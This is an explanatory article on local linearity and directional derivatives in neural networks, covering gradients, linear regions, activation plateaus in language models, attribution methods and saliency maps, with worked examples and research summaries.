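# Local linearity in neural networks and directional derivatives as explanations

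## What are local linearity and a directional derivative?

A function is locally linear near a point if small changes in its input produce nearly proportional changes in its output. A directional derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves in a chosen direction. Many methods for explaining neural networks use these two ideas. Where a network is close to linear, the directional derivative is enough to predict the effect of a small change in that direction, whether the change is to a pixel in an image, a human concept such as "striped", or a signal inside the model. Researchers disagree about how far such predictions hold and how much they explain.

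### A network as a function

Once training has set its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, a neural network is a fixed function that maps any input vector to an output. The input might be a list of pixel brightnesses or the numbers that represent the words of a text. In a simple network, each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a nonlinear function to every entry. The result is the layer's activation, which becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer produces logits, the scores for each class or each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A final step turns these scores into probabilities.

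A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With it one can write down a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x1, x2) = 3 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 2 ReLU(x1 − x2)

This network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and one logit. At the input (1, 0.5), each hidden unit receives 0.5 and passes it on unchanged, so the logit is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

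### Gradient, Jacobian and directional derivative

Suppose x1 rises slightly while x2 stays fixed. Both hidden units rise by the same amount, and the output rises by 3 − 2 = 1 times that amount. If x2 rises instead, the first unit rises, the second falls, and the output rises by 3 + 2 = 5 times the change. These two rates are the partial derivatives of f at (1, 0.5), and together they form the gradient, ∇f = (1, 5).

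When a function has several outputs, each has its own gradient, and stacking the gradients as rows gives the Jacobian matrix. The two hidden units, taken as outputs, have a Jacobian with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) at this point. The logit's gradient with respect to the hidden units is the row (3, −2), and multiplying it by this Jacobian gives (1, 5) again. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a whole network is the product of its layers' Jacobians. Moon (2025) shows in *From Black-Box to White-Box* that, for ordinary layers, each factor is the weight matrix with its rows scaled by the slope of the nonlinear function at the current input. The slopes vary with the input, so the Jacobian does too. In one of Moon's examples, a network with one input and four hidden units, the derivatives of the hidden units at the input 0.5 are about 0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073. A slight increase in the input therefore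 changes the first unit about ten times as much as the last.

The directional derivative generalises the partial derivative to movement that changes several coordinates at once. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, defines it for a point x and a direction v as the limit

D_v f(x) = lim (δ → 0) [f(x + δv) − f(x)] / δ

and shows that for a differentiable function it equals the dot product ∇f(x) · v. Along v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, the example gives 1 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.6. Doubling v doubles the result, so a comparison between directions makes sense only if the directions have comparable lengths. Among directions of length one, the output climbs fastest along the gradient itself, at a rate of √26, or about 5.1. At right angles to the gradient the rate is zero. A move from (1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.4), for instance, leaves the output at 0.5 although both inputs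 have changed.

A directional derivative can also be taken with respect to a hidden activation instead of the network's input. The gradient of the logit with respect to the hidden activation is (3, −2), and the same dot product gives the effect of pushing the activation in any direction. Methods for studying a model's internal state use this form of the definition.

### The first-order approximation and its remainder

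The gradient yields a prediction for small steps:

f(x + δv) = f(x) + δ ∇f(x) · v + R

The first two terms on the right are the first-order Taylor approximation, and R is the remainder, whatever the linear prediction misses. For a differentiable function R shrinks faster than the step, so that R/δ goes to zero as δ does. For a smooth function the leading part of R grows with the square of the step and in proportion to the curvature, the speed at which the gradient itself changes. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and its remainder is exactly zero until the step crosses a kink, a place where some hidden unit switches on or off. The example shows both cases:

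| Step along (0.6, 0.8) | Point reached | Actual output | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.6, 1.3) | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | (1.06, 0.58) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| −0.1 | (0.94, 0.42) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| −1 | (0.4, −0.3) | −1.4 | −4.1 |

In the last row, x1 + x2 − 1 is negative, so the first hidden unit is zero and most of the predicted fall does not occur.

A function is differentiable at a point only if it has a derivative along every direction and the rate along a sum of two directions is the sum of their rates. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* gives the counterexample x1³/(x1² + x2²), with the value 0 at the origin. Its rate there is 1 along (1, 0) and 0 along (0, 1), but 1/2 instead of 1 along (1, 1). ReLU networks are also not differentiable at their kinks. At (0.5, 0.5), both hidden units of the example receive exactly zero. Raising x1 from there increases the output at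 a rate of 1, while lowering x1 does not change it, so no single gradient describes both. Such points make up a vanishing share of all inputs, and in practice software assigns a slope to ReLU at zero.

### One backward pass for every direction

An image classifier may have hundreds of thousands of inputs, which can be moved in infinitely many directions. Because the derivative is linear, once we know the partial derivatives, we can compute the output's rate of change in any direction with a dot product, instead of estimating it by nudging the input and running the network again.

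Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the partial derivatives together. A forward pass computes the output and stores the intermediate values. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. In the example, it begins with the rates 3 and −2 for the two hidden units and multiplies each by the slope of ReLU, which is 1 for both. Summing over the paths back to each input gives 3 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 1 for x1 and 3 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 5 for x2. The rate along (0.6, 0.8), or any other direction, is the dot product of that direction with these partial derivatives.

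The calculation can also run forwards. Moving the input in the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes the inputs of the hidden units at rates of 1.4 and −0.2, so the output changes at a rate of 3 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.6. Each pass in this forward mode gives the rates of all the outputs for one direction, which is useful for finding how one change affects every logit. Backward mode covers all directions, but only one output per pass. Computing a full Jacobian for many logits takes many passes in either mode.

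Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, report that computing a gradient with the backward mode typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much, however many inputs there are. They timed the alternatives on a formula from physical chemistry with 50 variables. The backward mode took about twice as long as the function itself, the forward mode nearly eight times as long, and repeatedly nudging the inputs almost 29 times as long. The backward mode uses more memory, since the intermediate values must stay available until the pass returns to them.

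### Checking a derivative with a finite difference

Nudging remains useful as a test, because it needs only the function's values and so does not share the mistakes of the code that computes the gradient. The usual version, the central difference, takes one step each way:

D_v f(x) ≈ [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / 2δ

With δ = 0.1 the example gives (0.96 − 0.04) / 0.2 = 4.6, which matches the backward pass. With δ = 1 it gives (5.1 + 1.4) / 2 = 3.25. The gradient is correct in both cases, but the second result differs because the longer step crosses a kink.

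A very small step instead causes rounding error, because the computer stores each output to a limited number of digits and subtracting two nearly equal outputs loses most of them. *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (2026), a tutorial on optimisation, advises trying a range of steps. As the step shrinks, the error on a smooth function first falls with the square of the step, then rises as rounding error dominates, forming a V on logarithmic axes. In double precision, with about 16 significant digits, the best step is near 0.00001. If the error falls only in proportion to the step, the gradient code contains a mistake. The tutorial also warns against testing where the true derivative is close to zero, because the relative error is meaningless there.

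Language models usually run at much lower precision, which makes the best step larger. According to *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026), the best step for a first derivative scales with the cube root of the number format's rounding unit. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, that cube root is about 0.2, a step long enough for curvature to matter. The check can still work, however. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) reports a bfloat16 test on GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, that changed the weights instead of the input. The finite difference matched the derivative from backpropagation well at intermediate steps but not at very small or very large ones. The best step depended heavily on the model's size and the precision, so the paper recommends choosing it on the exact model being tested.

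### Three claims about linearity

Passing the check confirms that the function has a derivative at a point and that the code computes it correctly. It doesn't show that the linear approximation is good over a useful distance, and a good approximation wouldn't show that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations. Discussions of explanation methods often fail to separate these three claims.

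Even if a function has a derivative everywhere, a linear approximation can still predict it poorly at any scale of interest. For example, 0.01 sin(1000x) has a derivative of 10 at zero, so a step of 0.1 should raise the output by 1, but the output never exceeds 0.01. The derivative can also understate an input's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a function with a single ReLU that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, even though the input has moved the output from 0 to 1. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, using the Taylor expansion, that the partial derivatives are enough to explain a network's behaviour in a small neighbourhood of an input. This is correct, but the expansion doesn't give the size of that neighbourhood, which depends on the network, the input and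 the direction, and has to be measured.

A good linear approximation does not imply that concepts are directions. The approximation describes how outputs depend on activations, while a concept direction describes how activations depend on what is in the image or text. Suppose a layer has two activations, a1 and a2, and the output is a1 − a2. The linear prediction is then exact for steps of any length. Now let the concept be "exactly one of the two activations is positive". It is present at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and absent at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Along any direction, the scores within each pair add up to zero, so no direction can place both members of one pair above both members of the other. One can still name a direction after the concept and compute a derivative along it, but the calculation will not show that the name is wrong.

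A direction can also track a concept accurately without the output responding linearly to that concept. For example, the output may jump at a threshold and stay constant on either side of it. The directional derivative is then zero away from the threshold, even though the concept decides the outcome.

### Sensitivity and attribution

People commonly want to know how much a model's output would change if an input feature changed (sensitivity) and how much of the actual output is due to that feature (attribution). A derivative gives only the sensitivity, even when the model is perfectly linear. Suppose a linear model estimates a flat's monthly rent at 20 euros per square metre plus 150 euros for a balcony. For a flat of 60 square metres without a balcony, the sensitivities are the weights, 20 and 150. Attribution here multiplies each weight by its input, which gives 1,200 euros for the floor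 area and nothing for the balcony. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the units also differ, since sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and attribution in units of output.

Attribution also needs a baseline, the reference input against which it measures contributions. The floor area contributes 1,200 euros relative to a flat of zero size. Relative to a flat of 50 square metres, it contributes only 200 euros, but the sensitivity is still 20 euros per square metre.

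Mixing up the two can lead to wrong predictions. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) illustrates this with a linear model equivalent to x1 − x2, at the input (1, −1). The output is 2, and standard attribution methods credit each input with +1. These attributions correctly divide the output between the inputs, but they don't show how to change it. A reader who took the attribution vector (1, 1) as the direction that raises the output would be wrong, because the effects of increasing both inputs equally cancel.

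Researchers largely agree on what the attributions should be for a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that several widely used methods reduce to gradient times input for such a model, given a baseline of zero. The proof also holds if the model is linear only over the inputs used in the task. Outside that range the methods can give different attributions, and Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that the methods answer different questions rather than approximate one true explanation. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic behaviour, and derived reference sensitivities and attributions from the equations themselves. The network forecast almost perfectly, but its explanations could differ most from the references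 where its forecasts were best. A derivative computed from a network describes how the network responds to its inputs, and accurate predictions do not guarantee that the modelled system responds in the same way.

Gradient times input can give the wrong total when the baseline lies beyond a kink, as it does in the two-input ReLU network. At (1, 0.5) the method attributes 1 to x1 and 2.5 to x2, a total of 3.5, but the output there is only 0.5 higher than at the baseline (0, 0), where it is 0. The sensitivities of 1 and 5 are exact at (1, 0.5). The total is wrong because the first hidden unit is off at the baseline and for part of the way to (1, 0.5), and multiplying by the whole distance counts its contribution as if it were on throughout.

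## Over what distance does the linear approximation hold?

In a ReLU network, the linear prediction is exact up to the first kink, and a short formula gives the distance to it. In a large network this distance is tiny, but the prediction often stays accurate far beyond it. Researchers have to measure how far, because no formula gives this longer distance, which varies with the network, the direction and the kind of change. In language models, most single neurons affect the output almost linearly over a wide range, but gradually replacing a whole activation can leave the output nearly unchanged at first and then shift it abruptly.

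### Activation patterns and linear regions

At a given input, each ReLU unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The list of these states for all units is the activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, every ReLU simply multiplies by 1 or 0, so the whole network computes one linear function plus a constant. The two-input example from the previous section has four patterns:

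| Units on | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | x1 + 5x2 − 3 |
| First only | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 < x2 | 3x1 + 3x2 − 3 |
| Second only | x1 + x2 < 1 and x1 > x2 | −2x1 + 2x2 |
| Neither | x1 + x2 < 1 and x1 < x2 | 0 |

Each condition restricts the input to one side of a straight line, so each pattern occupies a wedge with its corner at (0.5, 0.5).

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that the same holds at any depth. Within one pattern, the number z that any unit receives is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant. Requiring z to be positive or negative therefore restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that meet all these requirements form a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided shape without dents.

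The boundary of a deeper unit bends where it meets the boundary of an earlier one. Suppose we add a second-layer unit to the example, with input 2h1 + h2 − 1.2, where h1 and h2 are the outputs of the first two units. Where both of those units are on, the new unit's boundary is the line 3x1 + x2 = 3.2. It bends at (0.8, 0.8), where it meets the second unit's boundary, and continues on the other side as the line x1 + x2 = 1.6.

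The set of inputs with the same activation pattern is convex, so if both ends of a step have the same pattern, every point between them does too, and the linear prediction is exact for the whole step. One forward pass at the far end is enough to check this. For the step from (1, 0.5) to (1.6, 1.3), both units are on at both ends, so the prediction of 5.1 was exact.

Neighbouring polyhedra occasionally share a linear function, for example when the unit that separates them has no effect on the output. They then belong to one linear region, which need not be convex.

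### The distance to the nearest boundary

Suppose a unit receives z at the input x, and z has the gradient ∇z. A small step δ changes z to z + ∇z · δ. The shortest step that brings this to zero runs straight along the gradient or against it, and its length is |z| / ‖∇z‖, where ‖∇z‖ is the length of the gradient. The distance from x to the nearest boundary, known as the margin, is the smallest of these lengths over all units:

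margin(x) = min over units of |z| / ‖∇z‖

The gradients at x are enough for this calculation because none of them changes before some unit reaches zero. The derivative usually changes beyond the margin, but it can stay the same because neighbouring polyhedra can share a linear function.

At (1, 0.5), both hidden units of the example receive 0.5, and their gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both have length √2, so the margin is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. Adding a unit can reduce the margin but never increase it. The additional second-layer unit would receive 0.3 at this point, with gradient (3, 1), which would reduce the margin to 0.3/√10, or about 0.095.

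One forward pass computes every z. Lee and colleagues compute the gradients of all units with additional forward passes, about one per input dimension, that run in parallel. They also use the margin to train networks with larger linear regions.

The margin is the distance in the worst direction, and a step in another direction may go much further. Along a direction v of length one, a unit reaches zero after a distance of |z| / |∇z · v| if the step moves z towards zero. Along (0.6, 0.8), the second unit of the example falls at a rate of 0.2 and turns off after a distance of 2.5. In the opposite direction, the first unit falls at a rate of 1.4 and turns off after 0.357.

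The distance to a given unit's boundary depends more strongly on direction as the number of inputs grows. In D dimensions, a gradient's component along a random direction is typically about 1/√D of the gradient's length. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the boundary is typically almost 400 times as far away in a random direction as it is by the shortest path. Meaningful changes to an image are not in random directions, so they may reach the boundary much sooner.

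### How many regions there are

The largest possible number of linear regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that typical networks have far fewer. They proved that in randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary shrinks no faster than one over the number of neurons. In their experiments, training did not change these results much. A network with millions of neurons still has extremely small regions.

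Regions far from any realistic input matter little for explanations, so Lee and colleagues propose counting only the regions that contain data points. The number of different activation patterns among the data gives an upper limit on this count, and the number of different Jacobians gives a lower limit. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak and colleagues found that trained image classifiers have smaller Jacobians near the training data than away from it, so their outputs change less there.

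Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) made a more recent count in Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They moved an activation from its value for one prompt to its value for another, and found that hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last layer had changed sign by the end. The true number of crossings is higher, because the count covers only one of the model's 24 layers and omits gates that switch back on the way. Qwen2's gates are smooth functions, so the model's response bends at each change of sign but has no sharp kink there.

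### Beyond the first boundary

When a step crosses a kink, the slope along the step changes by a fixed amount, so the prediction error starts at zero and grows with the distance past the kink. How fast it grows depends on how much the unit that switches there contributes to the slope. The prediction for the backward step of length 1 along (0.6, 0.8) was badly wrong because the unit that turned off had contributed 4.2 of the total slope of 4.6.

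In a large network a single unit usually contributes much less. For example, a step of length 1 might start with a slope of 1 and cross 100 evenly spaced kinks, each of which changes the slope by 0.01. If the changes alternate between down and up, the output rises by 0.995, almost the predicted 1. If every change is downward, the slope reaches zero at the end of the step and the output rises by only 0.505. For the same number of kinks, the error depends on whether their effects cancel. When the effects add up, the output follows a nearly smooth curve, in this case close to t − t²/2, where t is the distance along the step.

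In deep networks, the effects are less likely to stay small. The influence of a unit on the output depends on which later units are on, so changes in one layer compound with changes in the next. As a rough illustration, suppose a step turns off a random 5% of the active units in every layer. A path from input to output contributes to the gradient only if all its units remain on. About 60% of the paths that contributed before the step would still do so in a network with 10 layers, compared with about 8% in a network with 50.

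Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that in randomly initialised ReLU networks with ordinary layers, the correlation between the gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth. In a very deep network, the gradients along a line of inputs look like white noise, so the gradient at one point is almost no help in predicting the gradient a short distance away. The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with residual connections, which give the gradient a direct path by adding each layer's input to its output. These results are for untrained networks, so they do not establish how far a linear prediction holds in a trained one.

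### The linearity argument for adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. They rejected early explanations based on extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument starts with a linear score w · x in which each input may change by at most ε. The score rises most if every input moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The total rise is

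ε (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

If every input to a linear model changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the total rise grows with the number of inputs n. Suppose a colour image has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.01, and ε is 1/255, the smallest possible change in an 8-bit image. The score then rises by about 5.9. If the values change by the same amount with random signs, the score typically changes by only 0.015, because most of the effects cancel.

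The fast gradient sign method applies this idea to a neural network. It computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of the model's error on the correct label, and raises or lowers each input value by ε, according to the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25. A maxout network, which is piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

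A single gradient step should work this well if the network is roughly linear over that distance. However, an attack can change the predicted class even when the gradient is wrong about how much the score will change, so its success is weaker evidence of linearity than an accurate forecast of the output would be. DeepFool, an attack published by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard in 2016, tests the approximation more closely. It uses the gradient to estimate where the class will change, steps there, and repeats if the class hasn't changed, usually needing only a few rounds.

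Other work showed that linearity cannot fully explain adversarial examples. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin pointed out that adding pixels to an image also increases its ordinary score w · x, so the adversarial change need not grow relative to the score. They also gave examples of linear classifiers that small changes do not fool. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues studied networks trained to resist single-step attacks. Training had made the loss sharply curved near the data, so the gradient no longer gave the attack a useful direction. Other attacks still succeeded, so a network can be vulnerable without being close to linear.

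Robustness and linearity are separate properties, as Lee and colleagues note, because a stable gradient can be large or small. For example, a linear classifier with large weights is easy to attack, even though its gradient predicts every change in its score exactly.

### Curvature in smooth networks

Language models are transformers, a type of network that mostly uses smooth nonlinear functions. They have no exact linear regions, and curvature limits the approximation instead. Suppose that near x the Jacobian J changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The remainder R of a step δ adds up the differences between the Jacobian along the way and the Jacobian at the start:

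R = ∫₀¹ [J(x + tδ) − J(x)] δ dt

At a fraction t of the way, the difference is at most L t ‖δ‖. Integrating t from 0 to 1 gives a factor of one half, so

‖R‖ ≤ ½ L ‖δ‖²

For a single output f, this bound gives a safe distance. For a step of length s along v, the predicted change in f has size s |D_v f|. The error is at most a fraction τ of this size if s is no larger than 2τ |D_v f| / L. With a directional derivative of 4.6, an L of 10 and a tolerance of 10%, the safe distance is 0.092. When the directional derivative is near zero, so is the safe distance, because even a small error is then large relative to the prediction.

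L is hard to find because it depends on the largest curvature anywhere near x. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, estimate it for each layer of a transformer from a sample of activations. They compare the actual change with the linear prediction at each activation, calculate the value of L that this implies, and keep the largest. The estimate could be too low, because the curvature may be greater at an activation outside the sample.

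In a transformer, it makes sense to measure steps relative to the length of the activation, because the layers rescale their input to a standard size before using it. Rescaling alone causes little error for short steps. If we add a step of length 0.1 at right angles to an activation of length 1, then rescale the result to length 1, the step contributes 0.0995, compared with a linear prediction of 0.1. A step of length 1 contributes 0.71, compared with a prediction of 1.

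### Comparing the Jacobians of a language model

A transformer has a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which each block reads and adds to. A block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. If a block were linear, its Jacobian would be the same for every input.

Skifstad and colleagues tested how close real blocks come to this. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters, they computed 50 Jacobians of the block's output with respect to the residual stream at the last token. They compared the Jacobians in pairs, using a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score compares the few output directions in which each Jacobian produces the largest changes (its top left singular vectors), weighted by the size of those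 changes (the singular values).

For unrelated inputs, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, clouds, it was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. Random matrices served as a baseline for chance similarity. The paper reports the same general pattern for one Qwen and two Llama models. In Gemma-2-2B, some similarity remained even between prompts containing computer code and prompts in Japanese.

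These results show that a block's strongest responses tend to lie in similar output directions for different inputs, but not that the same change in the input produces the same response, because the score doesn't depend on the input directions. For example, a Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has a similarity of 1 to one with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), because both change only the first output, and by equally large amounts. But a step in the first input affects the output only under the first Jacobian. A Jacobian and its negative also have a similarity of 1, although their linear predictions are opposite. The score also doesn't measure the error of a linear prediction over any particular distance, and it covers one block at a time rather than the whole model.

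In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) compared the predicted and actual effects of changing activations in three sizes of GPT-2. They used ten text classification tasks, such as detecting toxic comments. For each task, they subtracted the average activation of one class from that of the other to get a concept direction. They pushed the last token's activation along this direction at each layer and measured the effect on the concept's strength at the end of the model. To predict the effects, they linearised each block, kept 32 dimensions and multiplied the resulting matrices.

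The predictions ranked the layers by effect almost perfectly in GPT-2 Large, the largest model. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was about 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.995 for GPT-2 Large. The main experiment used a push of length 0.1, and the agreement in GPT-2 Large remained high for lengths between 0.01 and 0.5.

This is a lenient test for two reasons. A correlation can be high when the predictions have the right pattern across layers but the wrong size. The measured effects are also central differences, which cancel the quadratic part of the remainder because it is the same for the forward and backward pushes. The agreement could therefore be excellent even if a push in one direction had a noticeably curved effect. The improvement in larger models is also hard to interpret, because a push of fixed length may be a smaller fraction of the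 activation in a larger model.

### Changing one neuron at a time

The linear approximation holds over much larger changes when they are made to single neurons. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activation of each of a random selection of MLP neurons in seven language models by up to 10 in either direction, which covers most of the values that activations normally take. They recorded the probability of the correct answer as the models answered factual questions.

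A neuron counted as linear if, for shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 in absolute value. By this standard, 92% to 97% of the neurons were linear in six of the models, which ranged from BERT to Llama2-70B, but only 65% were in Qwen2.5-7B. Over wider ranges, the correlation fell somewhat but remained strong.

A correlation of 0.95 allows a good deal of curvature. If a shift of x changed the output by x + 0.3x², the correlation between the shift and the change in output would be about 0.95 for shifts from −2 to 2. A shift of 2 would raise the output by 3.2, while a shift of −2 would lower it by only 0.8. The derivative at the starting point predicts a change of size 2 in both cases.

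Zhao and colleagues also compared the fitted slopes with the gradients from backpropagation. The magnitudes matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.961, but the signs often differed, and the average correlation with signs included was −0.429. Multiplying each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation improved the match considerably. The sign mismatch is puzzling because the slope of a straight line must equal its derivative, including the sign. The shifts may have changed the activation's magnitude, so that a positive shift made a negative activation more negative. Multiplying by the sign would then only convert between two conventions, and the mismatch would not be evidence against linearity.

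Zhao and colleagues explain their results with the first-order Taylor approximation. They reason that one neuron among many thousands has little influence, so even a large shift in it is a small change to the model's state. As this explanation implies, the approximation gets worse when many neurons change together. They shifted up to 4,096 neurons at once in BERT-base and Llama2-7B, by up to 0.5 each. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes fell as the number of neurons rose, but stayed at 0.7 or above. It fell further for larger shifts.

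### Plateaus around real activations

Experiments that change a whole activation have found a different pattern. Janiak and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word. They recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, moved it in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's, and ran the rest of the model at each of 50 points along the line. For these dissimilar endings, the last layer's output hardly changed at first, then jumped to near its value for the other prompt and hardly changed after that. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate.

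Researchers call the flat parts activation plateaus or stable regions. They are much larger than the polyhedra of a ReLU network. The path between two prompts usually crosses one plateau boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates change sign along it. Plateaus develop during training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the output of untrained models changed almost linearly along the path, and the jump at the boundary became sharper with more training and in larger models.

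The linear approximation is accurate near the centre of a plateau, where the derivative is close to zero and a small step has almost no effect. But the derivative there doesn't show how far away the jump is or how large it will be. Suppose the output follows the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−20(α − 0.5))) as α goes from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the derivative is about 0.0009, so the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.0009 over the whole path, while the output rises by almost 1. At the midpoint the derivative is 5, which predicts a rise of 2.5 over the remaining half, five times the actual rise of 0.5.

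This also explains how larger models can have both more accurate linear predictions and sharper jumps. The predictions were more accurate over the short steps used in the GPT-2 experiments, whereas the jumps appear on the much longer path between two prompts.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had described plateaus earlier in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They rotated activations of the smallest GPT-2 in random directions and measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after. For activations from real text, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by 68% of its length. Activations drawn at random showed no such plateau. This comparison matters because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so it would start out flat even if the logits responded linearly.

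The plateaus seem to depend on details of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested artificial activations built from directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. These activations did not have plateaus like those around real ones.

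*Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) investigates the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus gradually became flatter, and the jumps between them sharper, as more layers separated the change from the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. At the boundary between two plateaus, the MLP Jacobians became larger and more neurons changed sign per unit of distance. A linear prediction across one or two layers can therefore hold over a distance at which a prediction across the whole model fails.

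Researchers have not agreed on why plateaus exist. One theory is that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, so each active feature interferes slightly with others, and the models need to suppress this interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this theory in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* and also considered two alternatives. Training may have made the models robust to small disturbances, or later layers may return unusual activations to the normal range.

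Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested six newer models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. One was Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their own findings. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations in an early layer and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. The angle was smaller for directions that stood for a concept, such as gender or wealth, than for mixtures of two such directions, even after adjusting for how sensitive the model was to each direction on its own.

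An exponent p describes how mixing two directions changes the distance to the threshold. If the model responded linearly and the two directions had unrelated effects on the output, p would be 2, and an even mixture would cross the threshold at the same adjusted distance as either direction alone. Random directions gave values close to 2. Concept directions in Gemma-2-9B averaged 2.42, so an even mixture had to go about 6% further than a single direction.

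## What does the gradient with respect to the input explain?

The gradient with respect to the input shows which small changes to an image or text would change a chosen output fastest. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the pixels or as a score for each word. These displays depend on easily overlooked choices, such as which output to differentiate and whether to keep the signs. Plain gradients reflect a network's learned weights, but in language models the words with the highest gradient scores sometimes matter less to the prediction than words chosen at random.

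### From whole datasets to single predictions

In the 1990s, researchers measured the importance of a neural network's inputs over a whole dataset, for example to decide which inputs to remove. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining one prediction at a time, using the gradient of a class probability with respect to the input. A positive entry in this gradient means that a slight increase in the corresponding feature would make the class more probable.

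Baehrens and colleagues tried this on a Gaussian process classifier, which bases its predictions on similarity to training examples. The classifier used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations. They computed the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by their average derivative. Nine of the ten substructures known to promote mutations ranked near the top, and the tenth was rare in the data. Five substructures known to counteract mutations had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

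The individual gradients also showed an exception that was not visible in the averages. The epoxide, a group of atoms found in many of the compounds, generally had a positive derivative, but the derivative was slightly below zero in almost all steroids that contained one. Chemists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic.

The method fails where the probability reaches its maximum. The derivative can be zero in the middle of a cluster of examples from one class, even for the feature that separates the cluster from its neighbours. Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives there. These identify the feature but not whether to raise or lower it, and they don't help where the probability is completely flat.

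### Computing a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to a deep image classifier with 1,000 classes. They called the resulting heatmap a saliency map and computed it as follows:

1. Choose a class and take its logit as the output.
2. Run the network forward on the image, then backward from the logit to the pixels. This gives a derivative for each colour value of each pixel.
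3. Take the absolute value of every derivative.
4. For each pixel, keep the largest of the values for red, green and blue.

They repeated this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image and averaged the maps.

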